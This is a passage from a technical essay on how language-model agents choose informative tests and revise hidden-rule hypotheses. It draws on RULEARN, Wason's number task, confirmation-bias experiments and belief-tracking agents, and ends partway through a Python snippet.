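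Extra computation can also raise scores without any such analysis. In a separate comparison with Qwen2.5-7B as the actor, TTExplore with the trained thinker took 1.4 times as long as ReAct and raised the average score from 38.4 to 55.5. Choosing the best of five ordinary attempts took five times as long as ReAct and reached 66.3. An agent that gets only one attempt can't choose the best of five, so TTExplore is more relevant to a hidden-rule puzzle in which failures count.

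### Experiments that remove the belief or the rules

Two studies from October 2026 come closer to an ablation, though neither tests a hypothesis that the model merely writes in its prompt. In *LAMB* (2026), the agent learns to keep a belief about its situation as a set of internal vectors instead of text. The full agent completed 95.5% of 200 ALFWorld tasks. A retrained version whose action policy didn't receive the belief completed 82.0%, so the belief was useful. A third version had the same number of vectors but lacked the structure that separates what its hypotheses share from how they differ. It completed only 51.5%, far fewer than the version that acted without the belief. A poor hypothesis written as text may also hurt performance, since He and colleagues warn that an agent that follows a wrong hypothesis can do worse than the baseline.

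*EvoBelief* (2026) separates learning a rule from acting on it. Its agent normally relies on the model's prior knowledge, runs experiments, and commits to a rule once it has enough support. Without learned rules, the agent was competent where the environment mostly matched its expectations and almost always failed where one hidden rule contradicted them. On one task it unlocked a door on its fifteenth step, saw that it was closed but unlocked, and spent the rest of the episode trying to walk through it. Another version of the agent learned and validated rules but never carried out a plan based on them. Acting on the rules mainly mattered in tasks that required a chain of steps no single experiment could complete. In other tasks, running the experiments apparently provided much of the benefit, because an experiment could itself solve the task.

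This may help explain the difference between RULEARN's puzzles. Entering a code in the Escape Room is both an experiment and an attempt at the answer, so an agent can benefit from a good hypothesis immediately. In the Reactor, the agent must apply the rule over several reactions, and the written hypothesis did not clearly help there in the first version.

An agent must also be able to keep its hypotheses up to date. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) gives models tools for recording hypotheses, attaching evidence to them and marking them as supported or refuted. GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on every hypothesis in every run, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of them open on average. In one of three runs, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but it never attached the results to any hypothesis and abandoned all three. A builder can easily catch this failure by checking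 whether the hypothesis text or its recorded evidence ever changes.

A harness can limit the damage from a wrong hypothesis by treating it as provisional. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) gives an agent the proposed rule and a fresh copy of the environment, and tells it to verify, revise or reject the rule by acting. Only accepted rules enter the knowledge store given to later agents.

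## Choosing a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong

An agent can test its rule as instructed and still learn nothing if it picks a test that every plausible rule would pass. In the Reactor, for example, AA and A make AAA under all four rules.

### What a reaction can reveal

Suppose the agent knows the Reactor's four rules and considers them equally likely, which would be reasonable because He and colleagues wrote 25 puzzles for each. The table shows what four reactions produce under each rule and how much information the agent can expect from each one.

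| Reaction | Simple concatenation | Reverse concatenation | Middle insertion | Prefix replacement | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA + A | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | 0 bits |
| A + B | AB | BA | AB | AB | 0.81 bits |
| AB + CD | ABCD | CDAB | ACDB | ABCD | 1.5 bits |
| AB + C | ABC | CAB | ACB | AC + B | 2 bits |

The last column is a standard measure called expected information gain. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, define it in a form equivalent to

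gain(a) = H[p(y | a)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ, a)],

where a is the test, y is its result and θ is the hidden rule. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty and equals −Σ p log₂ p over the possible results. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the result before the test. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the rule, which is zero in the Reactor because the same input always gives the same product. For A + B, three rules predict AB and one predicts BA, so the gain is

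−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

AB + C has four equally likely products, so its gain is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to identify the rule.

An agent usually has to make AB before using it, so it would start with A + B. If that gives BA, the rule is reverse concatenation. If it gives AB, adding C shows which of the other three rules applies, so two reactions are always enough to identify the rule. The GPT-4o agent trying to make CADEA was lucky because its first product, CA, eliminated three of the four rules, whereas AC would have eliminated only one.

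Expected information gain measures only what the agent would learn from the next result, not whether the test advances its goal. If the target is ABC, AB + C is also an attempt at the answer, so it is a better choice than the table suggests.

A real agent doesn't have the list of rules and has to think of the alternatives itself. But it can use different letters and strings of different lengths, so that the product shows where every letter went. People seem to be better at planning informative tests. He and colleagues had graduate students judge the plans in half of the RULEARN puzzles. The students generally found people's plans more effective than the models', and people collected about 20% more varied observations.

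### Wason's number task

Psychologists have studied how people choose tests since 1960, when Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and told them these fit a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but 2-4-6 suggests something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Someone with that idea might test 8-10-12, which fits both rules and so can't show that the idea is wrong. Testing 1-2-3 would show this immediately, because the experimenter would say yes to a triple that doesn't fit the idea.

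The triple 8-10-12 is a compatible test, since it fits the person's current hypothesis, and 1-2-3 is an incompatible one. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, use the ratio between the two to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes:

I:C = Σ Iₑ / Σ Cₑ.

Iₑ and Cₑ are the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in game e, up to the first correct guess. A ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones. In Wason's study, the six people whose first announced rule was correct averaged 1.79. The others averaged 0.24, although most of them eventually found the rule.

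### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues replaced Wason's rule with 16 others, because a model may remember the original. Each game started with a triple that fit four rules, including the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the second number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated a guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fit the hidden rule. A second model translated each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fit the guess.

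They tested eight models, three of them both with and without a reasoning stage, and ran 80 games with each of the eleven resulting set-ups. With the ordinary prompt, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every set-up ran more compatible than incompatible tests, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72.

Even these success rates reflect lenient scoring, because a game counted as solved if any of the model's guesses was right, including one it later dropped. GPT-4o named the correct rule in 9 of its 80 games, each time before it had tested anything. In the other 71 games, 45 tests never led it to the rule.

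Success was higher where the ratio was higher, both with and without reasoning. The pattern also mostly holds within a single model. Jhaveri and colleagues tried three prompts with each of six reasoning models, and in 16 of the 18 combinations the ratio was higher in solved games than in unsolved ones. Part of this difference may come from how they counted, because an unsolved game includes all 45 tests, and a stuck model may use many of them on minor variations of the same triple.

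Success clearly doesn't depend on the ratio alone. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way. A model that answers without reasoning may sometimes break its own rule by accident, which would still count as an incompatible test.

### Two prompts borrowed from psychology

Psychologists had already found ways to make people test their ideas more critically, and Jhaveri and colleagues turned two of these into prompts. In **Think-in-Opposites**, they tell the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple that is the opposite in that respect. If the example is increasing, the model might try a decreasing triple.

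In **Dual-Goal**, the model must find two rules, one for the triples that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all others, called MED. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. A triple that doesn't fit the hidden rule is an example of MED, which the model must also describe, so it has a reason to look for such triples.

The table shows success rates, with the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests in brackets.

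| Model | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
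| **Without reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

The paper's abstract gives an average improvement from 42% to 56% for the six reasoning set-ups. Over all eleven set-ups, success rose from about 32% to 39%.

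Both prompts helped every reasoning model, and the average gains of 12 and 15 points are much too large to be due to chance. Some of the benefit may come from extra thinking, since Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn under Dual-Goal. But QwQ-32B wrote less under Think-in-Opposites and still improved. Its ratio barely changed, so it may have chosen better tests without choosing more incompatible ones.

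Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised scores by 6 points on average and Dual-Goal lowered them by 6. Dual-Goal hurt Qwen3-32B the most. That model solved 26 games with the ordinary prompt, 18 of them on its first guess, but only 8 with Dual-Goal, all on its first guess. So Dual-Goal worsened its first guesses, which came before any test, and testing never led it to the right rule after a wrong first guess. Stating two rules at once may be too much for a model that has to answer immediately. Think-in-Opposites is probably the better choice for such a model.

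### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the prompt unnecessary. They collected tests and reasoning that a model had produced under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained a model to produce the same output from the ordinary prompt. The training games used different rules from the evaluation games.

Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64% after training on its own output, slightly more than it had improved with the prompt. Qwen3-8B, trained the same way, improved from 21% to 35%, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance. It reached 59% when trained on the larger model's output instead. Much of that gain came from using a stronger model's output, because Qwen3-8B reached 44% even when the larger model had used the ordinary prompt.

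The researchers then gave the models trained on their own output a different puzzle, the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", and they turn on a machine according to a hidden rule, such as "any one of them is enough" or "all of them must be on it". The model chooses which objects to put on the machine and must identify both the blickets and the rule. Training only on the number game raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 77% and Qwen3-8B's from 32% to 34%. However, the prompt by itself raised Qwen3-32B's rate to 86%.

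In mathematics, by contrast, the smaller model gained more. The models could retry a problem up to five times after being told that their answer was wrong. Training raised the share of AIME 2025 competition problems that Qwen3-8B eventually solved from 33% to 60%, while Qwen3-32B's gain from 73% to 80% could easily be chance. Better retries may have little to do with confirmation bias, since the model doesn't choose any evidence in this task. The Blicket result is more relevant to agents, and it suggests that a sufficiently large model can apply the habit to a new kind of puzzle.

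A more exact method of choosing tests transferred less well. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li and colleagues wrote a program that tracks the probability of each possible answer and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to imitate it. On puzzles about hidden logic circuits, the model went from solving none to 93%, and models trained to imitate the program did consistently better than models trained to imitate a version that asked random questions. But the skill did not transfer to a type of puzzle that was not in the training data. Trying the opposite may be easier to reuse, because it doesn't require a list of possible answers.

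### When a compatible test is the better one

More incompatible tests aren't always better. In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a compatible test can also prove a hypothesis wrong if the true rule is narrower than the hypothesis. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, work through the possible cases. Suppose that someone sees 2-4-6 and guesses "three even numbers":

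| True rule | Problem with the guess | Test that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one even number | Too narrow | Incompatible: 1-2-3 fits the true rule |
| Even numbers in increasing order | Too broad | Compatible: 6-4-2 doesn't fit the true rule |
| Any numbers in increasing order | Overlaps with the true rule | Either of these: 1-3-5 fits, and 6-4-2 doesn't |

Compatible tests can never reveal the mistake in the first case, and incompatible tests can't reveal it in the second. The agent doesn't know which case it is in, so it should try both kinds of test.

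Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but say their hidden rules are generally broad. But the rules vary widely in how many triples they accept. "At least one odd number" accepts seven out of eight triples in the range they used, while "all end with 1" accepts only one in a thousand. If the true rule is "all end with 1", an agent that sees −1, −81, −91 and guesses "descending" can refute its guess with a compatible test such as 9-6-3, which descends but breaks the rule.

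In one of the paper's example games, the hidden rule is "all even", and the model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, gets a yes both times and keeps its guess. An incompatible test such as 2-4-6 would have refuted the guess, but so would a compatible one such as 3-5-5. The model's mistake was to test only even numbers, which the ratio doesn't measure.

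FALSIFYBENCH avoids some of this ambiguity by choosing examples that tend to make the model's first guess too narrow. The model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier when the hidden category is "animal". It will probably guess something like "vertebrates" first, and only an incompatible test can then show that the category is wider. The best of the twelve models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games. Models that ran a larger share of compatible tests succeeded less often (a rank correlation of −0.78). This is good evidence that incompatible tests help when the hypothesis is too narrow, but the benchmark is designed so that it usually is.

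An incompatible test also has to be well chosen. If the guess is "vertebrates", testing three chairs produces a no, as the guess predicts, while testing an ant, a crab and a squid produces a yes and refutes the guess. About three quarters of GPT-OSS-20B's tests were incompatible, and 59% of its tests refuted its current hypothesis, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.2-Chat refuted its hypothesis in 50% of its tests but solved more games, so a model evidently also needs a good replacement for the idea it refutes. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as a shared first letter, instead of meaning.

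Another experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues suggests that prompting models to run more incompatible tests doesn't always improve their success. Three Qwen3 models were given a list of twelve rules that fit the starting triple, told that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. Identifying the correct rule takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits, and four yes-or-no answers can provide at most 4. Think-in-Opposites doubled the ratio of incompatible tests for the two larger models, but their success rates stayed between 77% and 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues think the task was too easy for the prompt to make much difference. The additional incompatible tests may also have divided the remaining rules poorly.

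In RULEARN, the ratio is often misleading. A Reactor hypothesis predicts a product for every pair of strings, so no input violates it. In the Escape Room, the best test is usually a code that fits the hypothesis. The counting rule allows very few of the thousand possible codes, so if it is wrong, the door will probably reject at least one digit. Entering a code that the rule excludes would usually waste one of the three tries.

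Some hypotheses lead an agent to avoid the test that could refute them. Li and colleagues describe an Opus 5 agent that saw one combination fail in a Learn2Play Bench game about combining gems and concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems". Only another tier-3 combination could have shown that the ban was too broad, and the ban ruled that out. The agent treated its map of recipes as complete and repeated the same plan. This is a single case, but a harness could look for such bans and check how many observations support them.

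A more general safeguard is to have the agent write down a rival rule before each test and check that the rival and its current rule predict different results. This works for both the Reactor and number triples, and it catches the even-numbers mistake as soon as the agent lists "all even" as a rival. It still depends on the agent thinking of the right rival.

### What a test costs

A test takes actions, time or computation that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. People sometimes run tests even when they can already finish. In the ARC-AGI-3 game LS20, the player has to make a key match the figure on a goal, and stepping on a white plus turns the key. On the first level, one turn is enough. Aioanei and colleagues found that in 9 of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key again before entering the goal. This undid the match but let the player see the effect of the plus a second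 time.

Their model made such a second turn in one of four plays. In another sequence, the model treated the plus as an item it had collected and headed straight for the goal. Reaching the goal couldn't expose this mistake, because the goal would open either if collecting the plus was what mattered or if the key now matched. The model corrected itself several replies later. Knowing that the plus can be used repeatedly matters on the second level, where the key needs three turns.

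Aioanei and colleagues acknowledge that four plays are too few to show that people and the model differ. A player who turns the key again in half of all plays has a 31% chance of doing so in at most one of four. People may also have gone back for fun, and the study doesn't show that those who went back learned the game better.

The team also had AI readers examine 50 plays in which the model got stuck. The model had stated a rule in every play, and the readers judged that it had tested the rule properly before relying on it in 11, partly in 25 and not at all in 14. These numbers are shaky, because a second reading of 32 of the plays found proper tests in 21 of them, while the first had found proper tests in only 8 of the same 32. Individual cases are more informative. In one game about pouring paint, the model considered its table of pours confirmed because it had completed a level, but its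 solution never used a left pour, so completing the level had not tested that part of the table.

Being allowed to run experiments doesn't help every model. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), models have to reconstruct a hidden game-playing program from its behaviour, and they can write opponents that provoke it into revealing moves. *RevengeBench* measures how far the reconstruction's moves are from the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Writing opponents reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20 but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini. The stronger models designed opponents for a purpose, such as surviving longer to produce more varied situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Analysis also uses up steps, and some models spent all 30 steps of a round before submitting an answer. The most active models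 did this in about 70% of rounds.

To get their model to test its rules more often, Aioanei and colleagues trained it on 736 replies rewritten to include a check. The replies either compared a rule's predictions with the recorded moves or responded to a surprise by weighing different explanations. Among replies that defined a rule, the share that also checked it against the record rose from 18% to 82% after training. But in 30 games not used in training, the model completed only 55 levels, compared with 141 before, with the same limit of 48 minutes per game. Its typical reply grew from 378 tokens to 1,370.

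The extra checking may not have caused the whole decline, since the training changed other behaviour too and each model played the games only once. The checks may also have been the wrong kind. Comparing a rule with old records can expose an error, but it produces no new evidence for choosing between two rules that both fit. Weighing explanations after a surprise, the more relevant habit, rose only from 5% to 7% of the replies to surprises. Every training example also contained a check, so none showed a case where skipping it was the right decision.

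## Revising the hypothesis when the evidence contradicts it

A good test is wasted if the agent keeps a rule that fails it. This is a particular risk for the IDEA agent because the harness shows it the current hypothesis and plan at every step, with an instruction to act on them, so a wrong rule influences every action until the agent replaces it. The baseline agent may form the same wrong idea, but its prompt contains no instruction to stay with it.

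He and colleagues observed that an agent with a false hypothesis can do worse than the baseline if it fails to refine the hypothesis properly. They don't quantify this effect, and the averages don't show whether it happened. In the Reactor, where the agents' hypotheses were often wrong, GPT-4o did worse with IDEA in the first version and better in the final one, and either change could be due to chance. An average can also hide the harm, because correct hypotheses help in other puzzles. A direct measurement would compare the success of the IDEA and baseline agents on only the puzzles where the IDEA agent started with a wrong rule.

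### A failed prediction that the agent ignored

In one printed transcript, Llama-3 70B kept a rule that its own test had just refuted. The target was CCADD, and the sample reaction was XY + Z = ZXY. The agent hypothesized that materials combine in alphabetical order into the longest possible string of unique letters. It combined A and B to see whether they made AB, but they made BA.

The agent had both of the prompt's reasons for revising its hypothesis, since the result contradicted it and the plan was complete. Instead, it ran the reactor again. It reasoned that it had already tested the hypothesis with A and B, so it should continue with C and D. It seems to have assumed that the hypothesis had passed the first test simply because the test had been run.

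The sample reaction contradicted the hypothesis even before the test, because ZXY isn't in alphabetical order. Under this hypothesis the reactor could never make the target, which isn't in alphabetical order and repeats two letters. The hidden rule was reverse concatenation, and four reactions would have made the target: D + D = DD, DD + A = ADD, ADD + C = CADD and CADD + C = CCADD. Combining C and D would give DC, which again contradicts alphabetical order but doesn't help make the target.

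The transcript covers only one step, so the agent may have detected the problem later. But He and colleagues report that Llama-3 70B rarely revised its hypothesis in Reactor puzzles.

### A revision that made the rule worse

In another transcript, GPT-4o did revise its hypothesis, but the revision made it less accurate. The rule was to insert the second material into the middle of the first, as in the sample reaction XY + Z = XZY, and the target was ACB. The agent's hypothesis contained a correct formula, AB + C = ACB, but a muddled explanation that the second material goes at the end.

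That formula was also the recipe for the target. The agent needed only A + B = AB and then AB + C = ACB. Instead, it combined A and C to get AC, ran AC + B three times, getting ABC each time, and then made ABAC from ABC and A.

When the harness prompted the agent to check its hypothesis against these results, the agent switched to a rule in which the two materials combine without rearrangement. That rule predicts ACB for AC + B, a prediction the agent had just seen fail three times. It also gets ABC + A and the sample reaction wrong, so it explains only one of the four different reactions in the record, A + C = AC.

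The new rule may have come from that one reaction. The agent had planned to combine A and C and expected ACB, which is impossible without a B. When it got AC, it may have attributed the mismatch to the correct formula instead of the bad prediction. It next planned to combine B with XY, a string that appears only in the sample reaction.

An agent may revise its hypothesis correctly and still fail. In a third transcript, the target was again ACB but the rule was reverse concatenation. The agent first assumed plain joining, which its first reaction, A + B = BA, contradicted. It seems to have run eight reactions before revising, because the ninth and tenth in the log are the ones in its new plan. The new rule was correct, but the agent misstated the target as CBA and expected CA + B to produce it, when the rule gives BCA. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the 15-step limit. If the log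 is complete, though, the agent had seven steps left when it revised and needed only two, B + C = CB and CB + A = ACB.

A harness could catch some of these mistakes by comparing strings. The Reactor prompt already requires the agent to write out the reaction it expects, so the harness could start a revision whenever the real product differs. The agent would not have to notice the contradiction and decide to act on it. Before accepting a new rule, the harness could also have the model use it to predict the product of every recorded reaction, and reject the rule if any prediction is wrong. This check would have stopped GPT-4o's switch to plain joining if the model had applied its own rule correctly.

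### How often people and models improve their hypotheses

To find out how typical these transcripts are, He and colleagues had three graduate students who co-wrote the paper judge every hypothesis in a random half of the puzzles. A revision counted as effective if the new hypothesis was better than the old one, even if still wrong.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Found the exact rule | 43% | about 30% |
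| Found it with the first hypothesis | 13% | nearly all of these |
| Found it through revision | 30% | 5% |
| Revisions that improved the hypothesis | about 40% | under 20% |

Models made better first guesses than people. He et al. suggest that a model proposes a rule even when unsure, while people tend to hold back until they have seen more. But people then learned much more from their experiments than models did. They needed about four actions for each effective revision, fewer than the models.

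When people didn't have the rule at first, they later found it about a third of the time (30 out of 87). Models did so 7% of the time (5 out of 75), or about 2% if the paper's 5% is a share of the discoveries and not of the puzzles. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they had already solved many of the easier puzzles with their first guesses. But even if people eventually found the rule in every puzzle that a model guessed immediately, they would still have found it in 18 of the other 75, or 24%.

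The human figures come from at most about 75 attempts, and the models are all from 2024 or earlier. The gap in revision is too large to be due to chance, but it may be smaller for current models.

### Why success looks higher without revision

In the first version of the paper, He and colleagues also counted how often the IDEA agent succeeded when it revised its hypothesis and when it didn't. The table gives numbers calculated from their percentages. It leaves out the two smallest models, whose percentages are inconsistent with their overall success rates.

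| Model | Revised | Did not revise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 of 163 (31%) | 48 of 137 (35%) |
| Llama-3 70B | 37 of 150 (25%) | 54 of 150 (36%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 of 230 (9%) | 22 of 70 (31%) |

The table doesn't show that revising is harmful, even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because agents revise more often in hard puzzles, which they are less likely to solve anyway. Suppose an agent never revises on 100 easy puzzles and solves 60 of them. On 100 hard puzzles, it always revises and solves 20, but would have solved only 10 without revising. A table like this one would show 20% success with revision and 60% without, even though revising doubled the agent's success on the hard puzzles.

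Timing has the same effect, because an agent that opens the door on its second try has no reason to revise, while one that is still stuck after ten steps has had many chances to. So we can't tell from the table whether revision helps or hurts. To find out, one could start agents from the same wrong hypothesis in the same puzzles and let only half of them revise.

The low share of effective revisions is better evidence of a problem because the judges compared each new hypothesis directly with the one it replaced.

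### Keeping several hypotheses

An agent that considers only one possible rule has to come up with another when that rule fails, but an agent that considers several can shift its confidence to one that predicted the result.

*LAMB*, which stores an agent's beliefs as internal vectors, does this with eight hypotheses. After each action, it checks how probable each hypothesis had made the actual result. If hypothesis i gave the result a log probability of ℓᵢ, its evidence score is

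εᵢ = ℓᵢ − (average of ℓ over all eight hypotheses).

A hypothesis that predicted the result better than average gets a positive score. The agent uses the scores to update the hypotheses, and a trained network then gives each one a new weight.

An agent that keeps whole hypotheses retains information that it would lose by tracking its confidence in each part separately. In the gallery whose code is 211, an agent that has counted the blue paintings but doesn't know the order of the digits has three hypotheses: 211, 121 and 112. In each position, 1 is the more likely digit. An agent that tracked each digit separately and picked the most likely one would enter 111, which matches none of the three hypotheses.

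The benefit of the separate hypotheses is less certain. When the researchers retrained the agent without them, it completed 90.5% of 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 95.5% for the full version. This ten-task difference is only borderline evidence. The LAMB agent differed more clearly from a rival agent in how it handled failure. The rival, which kept a written summary of its progress, spent 20% of its actions retrying something that had failed without fixing the cause, while the LAMB agent never did this.

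The summary had probably omitted the evidence. In a test with 24 cases, a model had to identify an earlier observation from four candidates after eight further updates. It succeeded 33% of the time when given the summary, close to the 25% expected by chance, and every time when given the full history. An agent can't use a result to revise a rule if its memory no longer contains that result, so builders should keep the raw results even if the harness shortens everything else.

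For a strong model, the full history may be enough. Gemini-3-Flash solved 97.5% of the ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions with the full history and no special training, while LAMB solved 92.5%. Qwen3-8B, the much smaller model that LAMB builds on, solved only 62.5% with the full history, even after training on the task.

The hypotheses in these experiments were also about hidden facts, such as which drawer holds a laptop, and the training used the simulator's record of the true answers. Nobody has such a record for a rule the agent has never encountered, so the results don't show that LAMB would help in RULEARN.

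### Testing a rule before relying on it

*EvoBelief* deals with wrong rules by limiting how its agent can use untested ones. The agent writes each rule in the form "if condition C holds and I do A, then Y will happen". A new rule may lead to an experiment, but it can't guide ordinary actions until it has enough support from different episodes, objects and tests. The observation that suggested the rule isn't enough on its own, and a success that came from using the rule doesn't count as new support.

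Before each experiment, the agent decides which results would support the rule and which would count against it. If the required condition did not hold during the test, the agent treats the result as inconclusive. When a counterexample appears, the agent first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If a rule no longer has enough support, the agent stops relying on it but keeps its record, so later evidence can restore it. The agent retires a rule completely only when repeated counterexamples have left it with no support.

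The researchers tested this in grid worlds where the rule changes without warning. The agent must unlock a red door to reach a box in the next room. A blue key opens the door in the first 20 episodes and a green key in the next 20, while the red key never works. Two versions of the game have further rules that a model is unlikely to predict. The table gives success rates before and after the switch, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. WorldEvolver is a rival agent that updates a memory of past results when its predictions fail.

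| Version | Agent with tested rules | WorldEvolver | No learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 62% → 95% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push after unlocking | 78% → 82% | 7% → 17% | 2% → 0% |
| Less demanding control | 83% → 78% | 20% → 27% | 48% → 50% |

When the blue key stopped working, the agent dropped its rule about the door, experimented again and adopted a new rule. In the first version, it succeeded less often before the switch because it spent many early episodes experimenting.

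The two demanding versions used games the team had worked with during development. On new games, the agent solved 70% of episodes, compared with 1% without learned rules. The whole system produced that gap, so we can't tell from it how much the strict standard for accepting rules contributed. The experiments were clearly essential, because without them the agent did no better than with no learned rules.

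The approach also worked for numerical rules. In a laboratory game called DiscoveryWorld, the agent had to infer how a crystal's measured property determines a reactor's setting. It tested rival formulas, then used the surviving one to predict the result for a crystal it hadn't yet tried. With GPT-5.4, it completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones. None of the three comparison agents completed any.

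An agent in RULEARN couldn't follow the full procedure, because each puzzle lasts only 15 actions and the next one may have a different rule. It could still decide in advance what would refute its hypothesis. If Llama-3 70B had written "if A and B don't make AB, I will drop this rule", it would have been harder for the model to keep the rule after seeing BA.

Sometimes the contradiction appears long after the action that caused it. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* describes office software in which assigning an asset to an employee silently changes the asset's priority, so that a later transfer breaks company policy. The agent then has to work out which earlier action was responsible before it can test the suspected rule. The paper's full system beat the strongest comparison method by 5 to 15 percentage points on safe task completion.

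### When a failed test may not refute the rule

In the Reactor, one wrong prediction is enough to reject a rule, because the results never vary. In other environments, an action can fail even though the rule behind it is right. An agent that dropped its hypothesis after every failure there would soon discard the correct one.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how agents revise a hypothesis in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, using a puzzle that psychologists had given to 100 children aged 7 to 10. The children had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. An instructor had told them that each key opens the box of the same colour, which was true only of the red box. In fact, a key's number had to match the number of shapes on the box, and even the right key sometimes failed.

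In the model that Qin and colleagues propose, ρ is the agent's estimate of how reliable the keys are:

P(box opens) = ρ if the hypothesis says the key fits, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and a certain key fits only under the first. If a correct key works with probability ρ = 0.8, a failure has probability 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. After one failure, the probability of the first hypothesis is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. After a second failure, it is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. If correct keys always worked (ρ = 1), one failure would eliminate the first hypothesis. A single success eliminates the second hypothesis for any ρ, because a wrong key never works.

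Trying the same key again is reasonable if keys sometimes jam, and the children often did so. GPT-4o had no such reason to run AC + B three times. A builder who knows whether an environment is deterministic should tell the agent, because that determines how much weight the agent should give a single failure.

Qin and colleagues also had language models write their hypotheses as short programs and revise them as evidence came in. GPT-5.2 could complete the task with one hypothesis at a time, but in pilot runs GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 needed about ten to complete it consistently. The researchers didn't vary the number systematically, but together with the LAMB results, this difference suggests that keeping several hypotheses matters most for weaker models.

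Opening the boxes didn't require knowing the rule. Two thirds of the children opened all five, but only 15% could then apply the true rule to new boxes. Models that opened every box without finding the rule had combined separate explanations, so one box might open by colour and another by shape. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the rule, even with a full description of the boxes and reliable keys. Similarly, people in RULEARN solved 63% of puzzles but stated the exact rule in 43% of those that the students judged.

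Success can leave an agent with no reason to revise its rule. If the agent adds an exception each time the evidence contradicts the rule, the rule still fits everything the agent has seen. Testing the agent on a new box would expose this, as would counting the separate conditions in its rule.

### Longer reasoning

The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps an agent give up a wrong rule is indirect and mixed. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, and reasoning helped other models accept a stated order that contradicted what they knew. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much better on unfamiliar games when its harness kept its reasoning between moves.

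But reasoning that stays in the record can also preserve a mistake. Models in the grid-world experiment acted on reasoning inserted from another decision, so an agent's own early error could mislead it in the same way. This may have happened when Claude Opus 4.7 carried a false rule into the next level after a lucky success.

These studies don't separate the effect of how much the agent reasons from the effect of what it has already written. To do that, one could start from a record that ends just after a contradiction, such as A + B = BA, and vary both how long the model reasons and whether it can see its earlier reasoning. One would then count how often it revises its rule and how often the new rule fits every result. Without such a test, a cautious option is to request the revision in a fresh call that includes all the results but none of the old reasoning.

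## Writing the hypothesis as a program

When an agent writes a new rule as a program, it can check the rule against every recorded result more reliably, because the computer applies the rule. The harness can find wrong predictions without calling the model, and the agent can try a plan in the program before taking a real action.

### Checking a Reactor rule against the log

When GPT-4o switched from insertion to plain joining in the Reactor, its record held four different reactions. This code tests both rules on them:

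```
log = [("XY", "Z", "XZY"), ("A", "C", "AC"),
       ("AC", "B", "ABC"), ("ABC", "A", "ABAC")]

def join(first, second):
    return first + second

def insert(first, second):
    middle = (len(first) + 1) // 2
    return first[:middle] + second + first[middle:]

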